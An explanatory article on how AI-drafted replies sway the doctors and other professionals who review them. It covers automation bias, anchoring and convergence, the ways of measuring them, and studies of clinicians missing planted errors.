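# How AI drafts influence the professionals who review them

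## What does an expert do when reviewing an AI draft?

An AI draft is text or code that an AI system produces for a person to accept, edit or reject before anyone uses it. The reviewer is the person who checks the draft and answers for the final version, such as a doctor replying to a patient, a lawyer preparing a contract, a programmer adding a feature or a support agent handling a complaint. Until a few years ago, these people mostly wrote such things themselves or corrected the work of junior colleagues. Many of them now start with a complete draft. This seems safe, since the reviewer is an expert and can change every word. Researchers can measure how much of the draft reviewers keep and whether they should have kept it.

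The practice is widespread at the end of 2026, but its extent varies with the profession and with what the surveys count. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 19% of US physicians reported using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Among lawyers in firms, 70% use AI at least once a week, according to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), and correspondence and document creation are among the most common uses. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% use coding agents (programs that write and change code on instruction) weekly. In *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, 54% of companies reported using AI in customer service. Of those, 55%, or about three in ten of all the companies, had agent-assist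 tools, which help human agents find information and resolve cases. Only the medical figure measures drafting specifically. A lawyer who uses AI every week may only be searching for cases, and not every agent-assist tool writes replies.

### The swollen calf

In an invented case, Mr Ellis, who is 58 and had a knee operation three weeks ago, writes to his family doctor through the clinic's patient portal, a secure website for viewing records and sending messages. His left calf has been swollen and sore since Sunday, and he thinks he pulled a muscle on the stairs. He asks whether he can keep taking ibuprofen and when he can start stretching.

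His doctor has forty such messages waiting. Nearly 90% of US health systems now have a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, and message traffic rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. This volume makes drafts appealing. By the time the doctor opens the message, the records software has assembled a prompt (the text a language model receives) from Mr Ellis's message, parts of his record such as medicines, recent results and the last visit note, and standing instructions about tone and length. The software shows the model's reply beside the message, and the doctor can edit it or start from a blank page. Most live trials of such drafts ran in software from Epic, a large medical records vendor, and often used OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

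Suppose the draft for Mr Ellis reads as follows:

"It sounds like you've strained your calf. Your recent ultrasound showed no clot. Rest the leg, apply ice for fifteen minutes at a time and keep taking ibuprofen with food. Start gentle stretching after two or three days. Come in next week so we can check it."

This is mostly decent advice for a strained muscle, but swelling in one calf soon after an operation may mean a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. Part of the clot can break off and travel to the lungs, where it can kill. Mr Ellis needs an examination today and probably a scan, and he needs to know that he should call an ambulance if he has sudden breathlessness or chest pain.

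The sentence about the ultrasound is false. Mr Ellis's scan was two years ago and of the other leg. Unless the doctor opens the old report, the sentence stays in the draft, and it is the statement most likely to keep Mr Ellis at home.

The draft also omits any warning about breathlessness or chest pain. The doctor could check all fifty words against the record without noticing the omission. She has to supply the warning from her own knowledge while reading a text that seems complete.

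The doctor also has to check whether the draft addresses the right problem. Mr Ellis asked about ibuprofen and stretching, and the draft accepts his account of a pulled muscle. She could correct the scan, add a line about breathlessness, improve the stretching advice and still send a message about a strain. She ought to send an almost entirely new message, but to see that, she has to decide for herself what is wrong with the leg. When she wrote her own replies, she could hardly start without deciding this.

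Real drafts have faults like these. Researchers at Dartmouth built a tool that compares AI replies with physicians' replies, and used it to study 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that many of the AI replies were too long, didn't ask the patient for more information, and included wrong or irrelevant medical details. The missing questions matter most in a case like Mr Ellis's, where a doctor asks "Is it one leg or both?" and "Are you short of breath?" to find out which problem he has.

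Four terms describe what may happen between the draft and the sent message. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, or failing to notice what it left out. The doctor who lets the false scan through, or overlooks the absent warning, may be showing it. *Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value or text on a later judgment, so that the person adjusts too little away from it. On an empty page the doctor would have told Mr Ellis to come in today. Faced with "next week", she changes it to "in the next day or two" and believes that she has corrected it. She did think about the matter, unlike a doctor who merely clicks "send", but she thought about it from the wrong starting point. (Why either should happen to someone who knows better is a question for psychology.)

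*Framing* means what a draft treats as the problem, what it emphasises and how certain it sounds, as distinct from its individual facts. A draft framed around a "strained calf" can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *Convergence* is the tendency of final texts to resemble the draft, or one another, more than texts that people write without a draft. It is visible only across many messages. If two hundred doctors answer messages about calves from one model's drafts, their patients may all receive much the same reply. This is good if the reply includes the warning about breathlessness, but if it doesn't, patients may miss a warning that some of the doctors would have included when writing on their own.

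### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. Overlooking the absent warning would be an omission error, and trusting the false scan would be a commission error.

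In one of the report's experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights in which 100 events called for a response. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, while the others had only their instruments. The aid was silent on six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for the students without it. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They were undergraduates and not pilots, so the exact numbers may not apply to professionals, but the broader pattern should hold, because an aid can improve average performance and still make people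 do worse when it fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that experts as well as novices become complacent about automation, and that simple practice does not overcome this. In medicine, clinical decision support systems, such as software that warns a doctor about a dangerous prescription, prevent errors when they are right. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes how they may also replace the clinician's own checking, and notes that highly accurate automation increases the bias, making clinicians even less able to detect the rare failure. The most recent survey of the field, Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), finds good evidence from randomized trials that AI helps clinicians in narrow detection tasks such as breast screening, while the evidence that reliance on AI impairs them comes from single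 studies or studies with weak designs.

A cockpit alarm signals that something needs doing, but the pilot still has to do it. The draft reply to Mr Ellis is already written and needs only a click, a difference that may matter a good deal.

### Four ways to measure a draft's influence

The simplest measure is *edit distance*, usually defined as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of words or characters needed to turn the draft into the final version. Researchers often divide it by the length of the text. It is easy to calculate because the software already stores both versions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it with message length among the common measures in its 35 studies of AI-drafted replies.

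Edit distance doesn't measure how much a change matters. In the calf message, changing "next week" to "today" takes one substitution and one deletion, which is 4% of a fifty-word draft, but it may save Mr Ellis's life. Adding "Dear Mr Ellis, thank you for your message" takes eight edits and changes nothing of medical interest. A small distance may mean that the draft was good or that the reviewer was careless. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts they were offered, so a distance calculated only from those drafts describes the ones they already found promising. Edit distance also doesn't measure editing time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them, but a count of changed words can't test this, because a doctor may take five minutes to decide on "today".

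When a reviewer changes little, the draft may have been good or the reviewer careless. Researchers distinguish the two with *seeded errors*, which they put into drafts on purpose to see whether reviewers correct them. The *miss rate* for a kind of error is the share of drafts containing it that still contain it after review. If an experimenter removes the warning about breathlessness from 20 drafts and 13 of the edited messages still lack it, the miss rate for that omission is 65%. The method also works when the AI gives a judgment instead of a written draft. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers showed radiologists wrong AI ratings on 12 of 40 images, and the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those images.

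A miss rate doesn't measure how often real drafts contain the error. If one real draft in a hundred lacked the warning, a miss rate of 65% would mean 6.5 faulty messages in every thousand; if one in ten did, it would mean 65. The miss rate may also differ outside the laboratory. Readers have reason to become suspicious when 30% of the ratings are wrong, as in the mammography experiment, whereas a doctor who has seen two hundred sound drafts in a row does not. That would make experiments underestimate the miss rate at work. On the other hand, participants know that no patient will be harmed, and may check less carefully than they would at work. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

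Seeding works only where everyone accepts that the planted error is an error. For much professional writing that is less clear, and so researchers ask two or more experts to judge the same texts and measure their agreement. Raw agreement flatters the experts, since two people who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement *p*ₑ to expect from chance alone, given how often each expert uses each verdict:

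κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two doctors each judge 100 drafts as safe or unsafe to send. Both say "safe" for 80 drafts and "unsafe" for 5. The first doctor alone objects to 5 more, and the second alone to 10. They agree on 85 drafts, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.85. The first doctor says "safe" 90 times and the second 85 times, so by chance they would both say "safe" in 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of cases and both say "unsafe" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is the sum of these, 0.78. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 85% is rather poor in this case, and the doctors disagree on 15 of the 20 drafts that at least one of them called unsafe.

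Kappa measures agreement, and experts can agree on a mistake. If both doctors read the same draft about a strained calf, the draft may lead them to the same wrong verdict, which raises kappa even though their judgment is worse. Kappa is also unreliable when one verdict is rare, as "unsafe" usually is. If both doctors approve all 100 drafts, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1, and the formula divides zero by zero.

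Researchers can't tell from any of these measures what the reviewer would have written alone. They need a comparison with work done without a draft, ideally by randomly assigning professionals to write with or without one. The NASA experiment had this design, which is why researchers can say that the aid caused the missed events. Without the unaided group, 2.44 misses out of six might have been ordinary inattention. Anchoring and convergence are differences from unaided work, so a study without an unaided group can at most suggest them.

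Even a good comparison doesn't show how a draft affected the result. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and physicians without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Access evidently did little for the physicians, but the scores don't show whether they ignored good suggestions, failed to ask for them or disbelieved them. A difference between the groups wouldn't prove harm either, since a doctor who adopts a better idea from a draft also departs from what she would have written alone. The answer also depends on which unaided doctor the researchers choose for the comparison. A doctor with ten quiet minutes for Mr Ellis would probably ask about his breathing, while one with thirty-nine other messages waiting might write "rest it, and come in next week" even without an AI draft.

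## Why might a draft sway an expert who is free to change it?

The doctor answering Mr Ellis knows what a swollen calf after surgery can mean, and she can delete the whole draft. The draft can change what she sends only by affecting what she thinks of, what she checks or how much work she is willing to do. Psychologists have explanations for all three effects, but they developed most of these explanations by studying quiz questions, simple visual tasks and X-rays, long before anyone reviewed AI drafts. Researchers have since tested only some of them on AI output.

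### A wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among people who started from 65, although the number had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

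Starting points that people work out for themselves have a similar influence. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. In five seconds, a student can do only the first few multiplications and must guess the rest. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. A half-finished calculation is more like an AI draft than the wheel is, because it is part of the work. The students' estimates still stayed far too close to it.

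Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to *insufficient adjustment*. Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) adds that people adjust too little because they stop at the first value that seems plausible. They test the starting value, shift it if it seems wrong, and repeat until a value passes. Usually a range of values would pass, so people who start outside it stop at the edge nearest their starting value.

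This would explain why Mr Ellis's doctor might change "next week" only to "in the next day or two". If she considers any appointment within two days defensible, she stops revising once she reaches that limit. If the draft had said "today", she would have had no reason to change it.

If people adjust away from an anchor step by step, those with less time should end closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no effect of time pressure in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number that was about half or twice the true length. Their estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high numbers, and a time limit did not significantly change that gap. In another, people under time pressure answered in about 4 seconds and the rest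 in about 10, but the anchors affected both groups similarly. The researchers conclude that the current version of the adjustment model is wrong, though they suspect that a version in which people adjust back and forth may be right. A few seconds in a quiz differ from a few minutes in a clinic, but these results give little reason to expect that more time alone would make a doctor less influenced by "next week" in a draft.

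### Evidence that fits

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, pointed out that adjustment can't explain anchoring on a value that is already plausible. They cite an experiment in which people's estimates of a house's price depended on whether they had seen a price of $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900. The real listing price was $74,900, so all four were believable and nobody had an obvious reason to adjust.

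Their alternative is *selective accessibility*, in which people selectively recall evidence that fits the anchor. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is about that long, perhaps picturing it running from one end of the United States to the other. If the anchor is 200 miles, the person need only picture Louisiana. When the person then estimates the length, the thoughts that fitted the anchor are the easiest to recall, so the person bases the estimate on them.

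Strack and Mussweiler tested whether a number sways estimates simply by sticking in the mind. They asked 32 students about the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral. A student might first say whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and then estimate either its height or its width. If the number simply stuck in the mind, it should have affected both estimates equally. But estimates made after high and low numbers differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, and by only 0.24 when they did not. What the students thought about when making the comparison evidently mattered more than the number.

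This account is easier to apply to prose, because a draft contains a hypothesis even if it has no numbers. When the doctor reads "you've strained your calf" and considers whether it is right, she thinks of the stairs, the soreness and Mr Ellis's own opinion, which are all real evidence. The operation three weeks ago, which is evidence for a clot, may come to mind later or not at all. This can happen even if she doesn't trust the draft, as long as she takes it seriously enough to test it.

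Selective accessibility has also fared poorly in later experiments, and Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified. A recent conference paper, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, argues that both mechanisms play a part. The evidence for anchoring itself is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. FORRT's replication record for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to repeat Epley and Gilovich's experiments. In these replications, anchoring was robust, but warning people about it made no reliable difference.

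AI suggestions have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective labelling tasks, some of them with labels suggested by a language model. Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them, and the overall pattern of labels moved towards the model's. These workers also became more confident but no faster, so it is hard to attribute the shift to saving time. The experiment doesn't show whether they adjusted too little from the suggested label or recalled evidence selectively, and choosing a label is a much smaller job than editing a letter. Studies of oncologists and primary-care doctors who edit AI replies are closer to Mr Ellis's case.

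### When errors are rare

People who seldom find an error tend to look less carefully for the next one. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people searched images for target letters, with boxes marking what a simulated machine-learning system had supposedly found. As the boxes became more accurate, people became faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. People who overestimated the system's accuracy did much worse on targets that had no box, apparently because they did not search the rest of the image.

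Trained specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare, even without AI. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. In the clinic, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists reviewed the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. In laboratory searches, part of the effect seems to come from haste, since people can catch many of their own mistakes when they have a chance to correct their last response. A doctor can reread a reply before sending it, but after that she will probably not see it again unless something goes wrong.

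Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for AI-written work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that still passed the available checks. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, but they suggest that a single success can undo the warning effect of a visible failure.

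### The price of checking

Less checking is not always a lapse, because checking takes time that the reviewer could use for something else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *k* the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, *R* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes that somebody loses if it goes out. Checking pays only if *q* is above a threshold *t*, and the best checking time is then *V*:

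*t* = *k* / (*c* − *R*)

*V* = *k* × ln(*q* / *t*)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. The threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If the AI improves and only 1% contain one, she should spend less than a minute. Either way, about 0.85% of all drafts still contain an error after her review. A better AI makes her work faster but no more accurate, until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error and she should stop checking them.

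In this model, misplaced trust can waste more time than it saves. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer believes that only 1% do. She saves nearly 12 minutes of checking per draft, but lets an error through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. Counting the time that others lose on those errors, the total time per draft is 33.5 minutes higher than it would be if she knew the true error rate. She may never learn this, because she saves the time herself and the loss may fall on a patient or a colleague.

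A similar calculation explains why she might edit a draft that she ought to replace. Accepting the reply to Mr Ellis takes one click, and changing "next week" takes a few seconds. Starting again takes several minutes, and 39 other messages are waiting, so she has an incentive to treat any problem as one that a small edit can fix. Lijo's model doesn't cover this choice. Lijo also assumes that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error, which is reasonable for a wrong figure but less so for a mistaken diagnosis that the reviewer shares. Some of the model's predictions have been tested, but only on AI reviewers, so they remain theoretical for human reviewers.

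### Missing sentences and smooth ones

The missing warning about breathlessness is probably harder to catch than the false sentence about the ultrasound, because a doctor who reads the false sentence at least knows which report to check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, explains that a clinician has to recognise what is absent to identify an omission.

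There is some evidence from AI drafts that omissions are a problem, since the review draws partly on simulations in which errors went uncorrected. The explanation comes mostly from other tasks. The students in the NASA simulator missed far more events when their aid was silent, and the people searching for letters missed targets that weren't marked with a box. Both groups seem to have taken the lack of a signal to mean there was nothing to find. Reviewers may likewise assume that a complete-looking draft already includes everything that matters.

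Fluent wording may add to this assumption. When a junior colleague doesn't understand a case, the note is often muddled too, which alerts the reader to a problem. By contrast, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, on AI in clinical documentation, points out that a language model's output is fluent whether or not it is correct. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in AI drafts, but this doesn't show that reviewers rely on it. A direct test would give professionals the same error in polished and in clumsy wording and compare how often they miss it.

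Tversky and Kahneman described a related mistake, which they called the *illusion of validity*. People feel more confident in a prediction when the evidence for it is consistent. For example, they predict the final average of a student with straight Bs more confidently than that of a student with As and Cs. But evidence is often consistent because it is redundant, and redundant evidence supports a prediction less than independent evidence does. In the calf draft, the diagnosis, the ice, the stretching and the relaxed appointment agree because they all follow from one guess, so the doctor should not count them as four reasons to believe it. The claim that she would do so is an inference from other kinds of judgment, not from a test on AI drafts.

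### When it is rational to follow

None of this proves that a reviewer who moves towards a draft is making a mistake. Any influence from the number on the wheel is an error because the number contains no information about the United Nations, but an AI draft usually contains a good deal of relevant information, so it can be sensible for a reviewer to change her mind after reading it.

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) questions whether an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues showed anchoring bias. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that the experimenters had described as 85% accurate. It was that accurate during training, but only around 60% accurate in the main task. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who did not, and Rastogi and colleagues treated this as evidence of anchoring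 bias. Collins replies that the workers drew a reasonable conclusion from what the experimenters had told them. When the AI was right, those who saw its predictions did better, and overall the groups performed about equally. Collins thinks people more commonly make the opposite mistake, adjusting a superior algorithm's answer and making it worse.

Researchers who study advice measure its influence with the *weight on advice*:

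weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose that, without a draft, a doctor would tell a patient to rest for 6 days after a minor procedure. The draft recommends 2, and she writes 3. The weight is (3 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 0.75, so she has moved three quarters of the way to the draft. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the draft and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate each of them is. Let *H* be the variance of the doctor's errors, which measures how widely they scatter, and *A* the variance of the AI's errors. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, a final answer with weight *w* has an error variance of (1 − *w*)²*H* + *w*²*A*. This is smallest when

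*w* = *H* / (*H* + *A*)

If the doctor and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the draft is 0.5, and she should have written 4. A weight of 0.75 would be right if the AI's error variance were a third of hers. Even with equal accuracy, her overreaction does little harm. If each has an error variance of 1, her final estimate has a variance of 0.5 with a weight of 0.5 and 0.625 with a weight of 0.75, so she is still more accurate, on average, than she would have been alone.

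Their errors may also be related, for example because both relied on the same misleading message from the patient. If *C* is the covariance of the errors, which measures how far they go wrong together, the general formula is

*w* = (*H* − *C*) / (*H* + *A* − 2*C*)

If the expert's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, combining their estimates helps less. The best weight on the AI's estimate is still 0.5 when the two are equally accurate, but if both error variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the best combination has an error variance of 0.9. If the AI consistently errs in one direction, *A* must also include the square of its average error, which lowers the best weight on its estimate.

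The formula is hard to apply to prose. There is no midpoint between "strained muscle" and "possible clot" as there is between six days and two, and a message that gives half its space to each could be worse than either. A draft also contains many claims that should get different weights. The doctor should give the ultrasound sentence a weight of 0, but may be right to give the advice to rest a weight of nearly 1. A researcher could convert texts into numbers and measure the distances between them, but a safe message and a dangerous one can be only a small distance apart.

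Also, if the doctor reads the draft first, nobody knows what her initial answer would have been. Experimenters can ask for it beforehand, as in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's judgment and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed. But they had already committed to an answer, unlike a doctor who opens a message with a draft beside it.

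Collins's objection succeeds against anyone who treats influence alone as bias, but it is a weaker defence of review. An employer who asks a doctor to check drafts wants her to catch the rare bad one. Giving every draft a high weight may be good for her average accuracy but make her useless for catching bad drafts. A better test of review is whether she gives bad drafts less weight than good ones. The workers in Rastogi and colleagues' study were poor at this. Across the experimental conditions, whatever made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong also made them less likely to follow it when it was right.

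### A wrong answer or a changed question

Experts who use AI often say they would notice a bad suggestion. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, accepts that they often can, but argues that it is different to notice a shift in their view of the whole problem. A scientist can reject every comment an AI makes on her grant proposal and still end up thinking about the problems it raised instead of the ones that mattered before. She can check each suggestion against what she knows, but to detect the shift she would have to compare her present view with the one she would otherwise have had, which she can't observe. Introspection is a poor substitute for that comparison. In one of Requarth's examples, estate agents whose valuations followed a manipulated listing price largely denied that it had influenced them.

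AI text can shift people's views, at least on political and social questions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some received suggested phrases from a language model that the researchers had instructed to favour such tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those of people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

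An edit distance could not have measured the AI's influence on these people, because their essays contained none of its text. Most participants in the experiments denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some of them in advance that the suggestions were biased, but their attitudes shifted just as much. The researchers can't say why. One possibility they mention is that the suggestions made one side's arguments easier to recall, which is close to Strack and Mussweiler's account of anchoring.

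Warnings can work in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who learned that AI systems can err picked up less of an AI's bias in a classification task. Perhaps a warning helps when people can check each answer against something in front of them, but not when the AI influences which arguments they think of. If so, knowing that drafts contain mistakes will protect a doctor better against the false ultrasound than against the strained calf.

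A model can influence an expert without being deliberately slanted. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. A writer may accept that change as a matter of tone, although it alters what the essay claims. Similarly, a doctor might accept a draft message that mentions a clot as one of several possibilities when she thinks it is urgent to rule one out.

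Williams-Ceci's participants were not professionals working in their own field, and one medical trial found no sign of such influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received an AI-written report before seeing a patient. Researchers who read the doctors' clinical notes could identify who had received a report little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though comparing notes could miss a subtle change of emphasis. The specialists could also check the report against the patient's answers, while the doctor reading Mr Ellis's message can't check the draft against an examination unless she calls him in.

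## Do doctors who edit AI replies to patients adopt the draft's advice?

Six oncologists in Boston did much the same work as Mr Ellis's doctor, first without AI drafts and then with them. For *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to help invent 100 cancer patients, each with a short medical record and a message to the doctor. In the first stage, each oncologist answered 26 messages from scratch. In the second, each received 26 different cases with draft replies from GPT-4, which they could edit freely. Each stage covered all 100 cases and produced 156 replies, because 56 of the cases were answered by two doctors each. The researchers did not tell the doctors who had written the drafts, and the doctors thought a human had written 31% of them.

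The experiment, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, used GPT-4, which is now long out of date. How doctors edit has probably changed less than the drafts have.

### From 169 words to 160

The oncologists shortened GPT-4's drafts only slightly, from an average of 169 words to 160, although the replies they wrote without AI averaged 34. The edited replies were also about as hard to read as the drafts, and much harder than the replies written without AI.

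The researchers sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts in their overall mix of content, but both differed clearly from the replies doctors wrote without a draft. In those, doctors more often told patients to come in, or said what they would do next, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test. The drafts and edited replies more often explained the illness at length and told patients how to look after themselves and what to do if things got worse. The evidence is weakest for the drop in advice to come in urgently. Where two doctors had answered the same case, the researchers could use either doctor's reply in the comparison, and the drop was significant with only one of the two sets of replies.

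A draft of this kind might well tell Mr Ellis to call an ambulance if he becomes breathless, which is advice he needs, but not tell him to come in today, even though his leg is already swollen.

The oncologists did edit the drafts to put more emphasis on action. The phrases they deleted most often included "it is important", and those they added included "to come in". Their edits made the drafts more like the replies they wrote themselves, but large differences remained. Anchoring could explain this, but the oncologists may also have found the extra material useful or seen no reason to spend time deleting it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

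Agreement between the doctors rose too. When two of them answered the same case without a draft, their agreement on what to include was barely above chance, with an average kappa of 0.10. With drafts, kappa was 0.52. Both doctors had the same draft, so they would have agreed perfectly if neither had changed it.

Chen and colleagues think some of this may be a gain, because patients get explanations that a busy doctor has no time to write, and the advice depends less on which doctor answers. Doctors writing without a draft agreed so little (a kappa of 0.10) that their replies are a poor standard to preserve. But the researchers also think the loss of direct clinical advice is the change most likely to affect patients soon, especially in urgent cases. They recorded what the replies contained, not whether the advice was right, so it remains unclear whether the patients called in by doctors writing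 without a draft needed to be seen.

The doctors judged that 11 of the 156 drafts could cause severe harm if left unedited, and that one could cause death. They made larger changes to drafts they considered more harmful. This is only partly reassuring, because the same doctors edited and judged the drafts. If a doctor overlooked a danger, the draft would count as safe and would also show few edits.

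The design has other weaknesses. Every doctor wrote unaided first, so practice, boredom or fatigue could account for part of the difference between the stages, though fatigue is unlikely to explain why replies grew from 34 words to 160. Milder cases in the second stage could not explain the difference, since the doctors rated 34% of cases as severe in that stage and 22% in the first. The patients were imaginary, and there were only six doctors, all from one specialty.

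### Cataract questions

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three different surgeons answered each question. One wrote from scratch, one edited a draft by GPT-4o, and one told the model what to change. The researchers avoided the problem of order by varying the sequence in which the surgeons used these methods.

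The surgeons who could edit the text directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Even so, colleagues who did not know how each answer was written rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the handwritten ones. They rated 14 handwritten answers and 7 directly edited ones as harmful. Surgeons took 28 seconds per answer when working from a draft and 52 when writing their own, but the saving came from the drafts they left unchanged. When they made changes, they took 50 seconds.

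The handwritten answers averaged only 90 characters, against 335 for the directly edited ones, so the raters could probably tell them apart and may have rewarded length. The questions were also general, on topics such as swimming after surgery, so the answers couldn't misreport a patient's scan or miss a symptom in the message. But much of the mail in a doctor's inbox is just as routine, and the drafts seem to have helped with questions of that kind. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports a similar result for retina specialists, whose answers scored highest for quality when they worked with GPT-4.

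One draft said that patients could wash their heads one week after surgery. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it because "it's not completely wrong". His account closely resembles anchoring. Epley and Gilovich's theory, in which people adjust only until they reach a plausible value, would predict that he would leave the draft alone, since one week was already plausible to him. The surgeons tended to leave advice that merely differed from their own practice, but they corrected statements that they considered false. When a draft said that no needle goes into the eye, one surgeon reversed the answer and another had the sentence removed.

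Keeping the draft's advice when it differs from the doctor's own may be sensible for routine matters. Another surgeon said that a hospital would want all its doctors to tell patients the same thing about when to come back after surgery. Keeping the draft's advice is riskier when a doctor can't easily tell whether it is wrong or just different from their own. For example, Mr Ellis's draft recommends an appointment next week, which is not completely wrong for a strained calf.

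### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice serious mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI drafts. Four drafts contained deliberate errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, much like the draft for Mr Ellis. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug.

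PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitored only whether doctors edited drafts would count those messages as properly reviewed.

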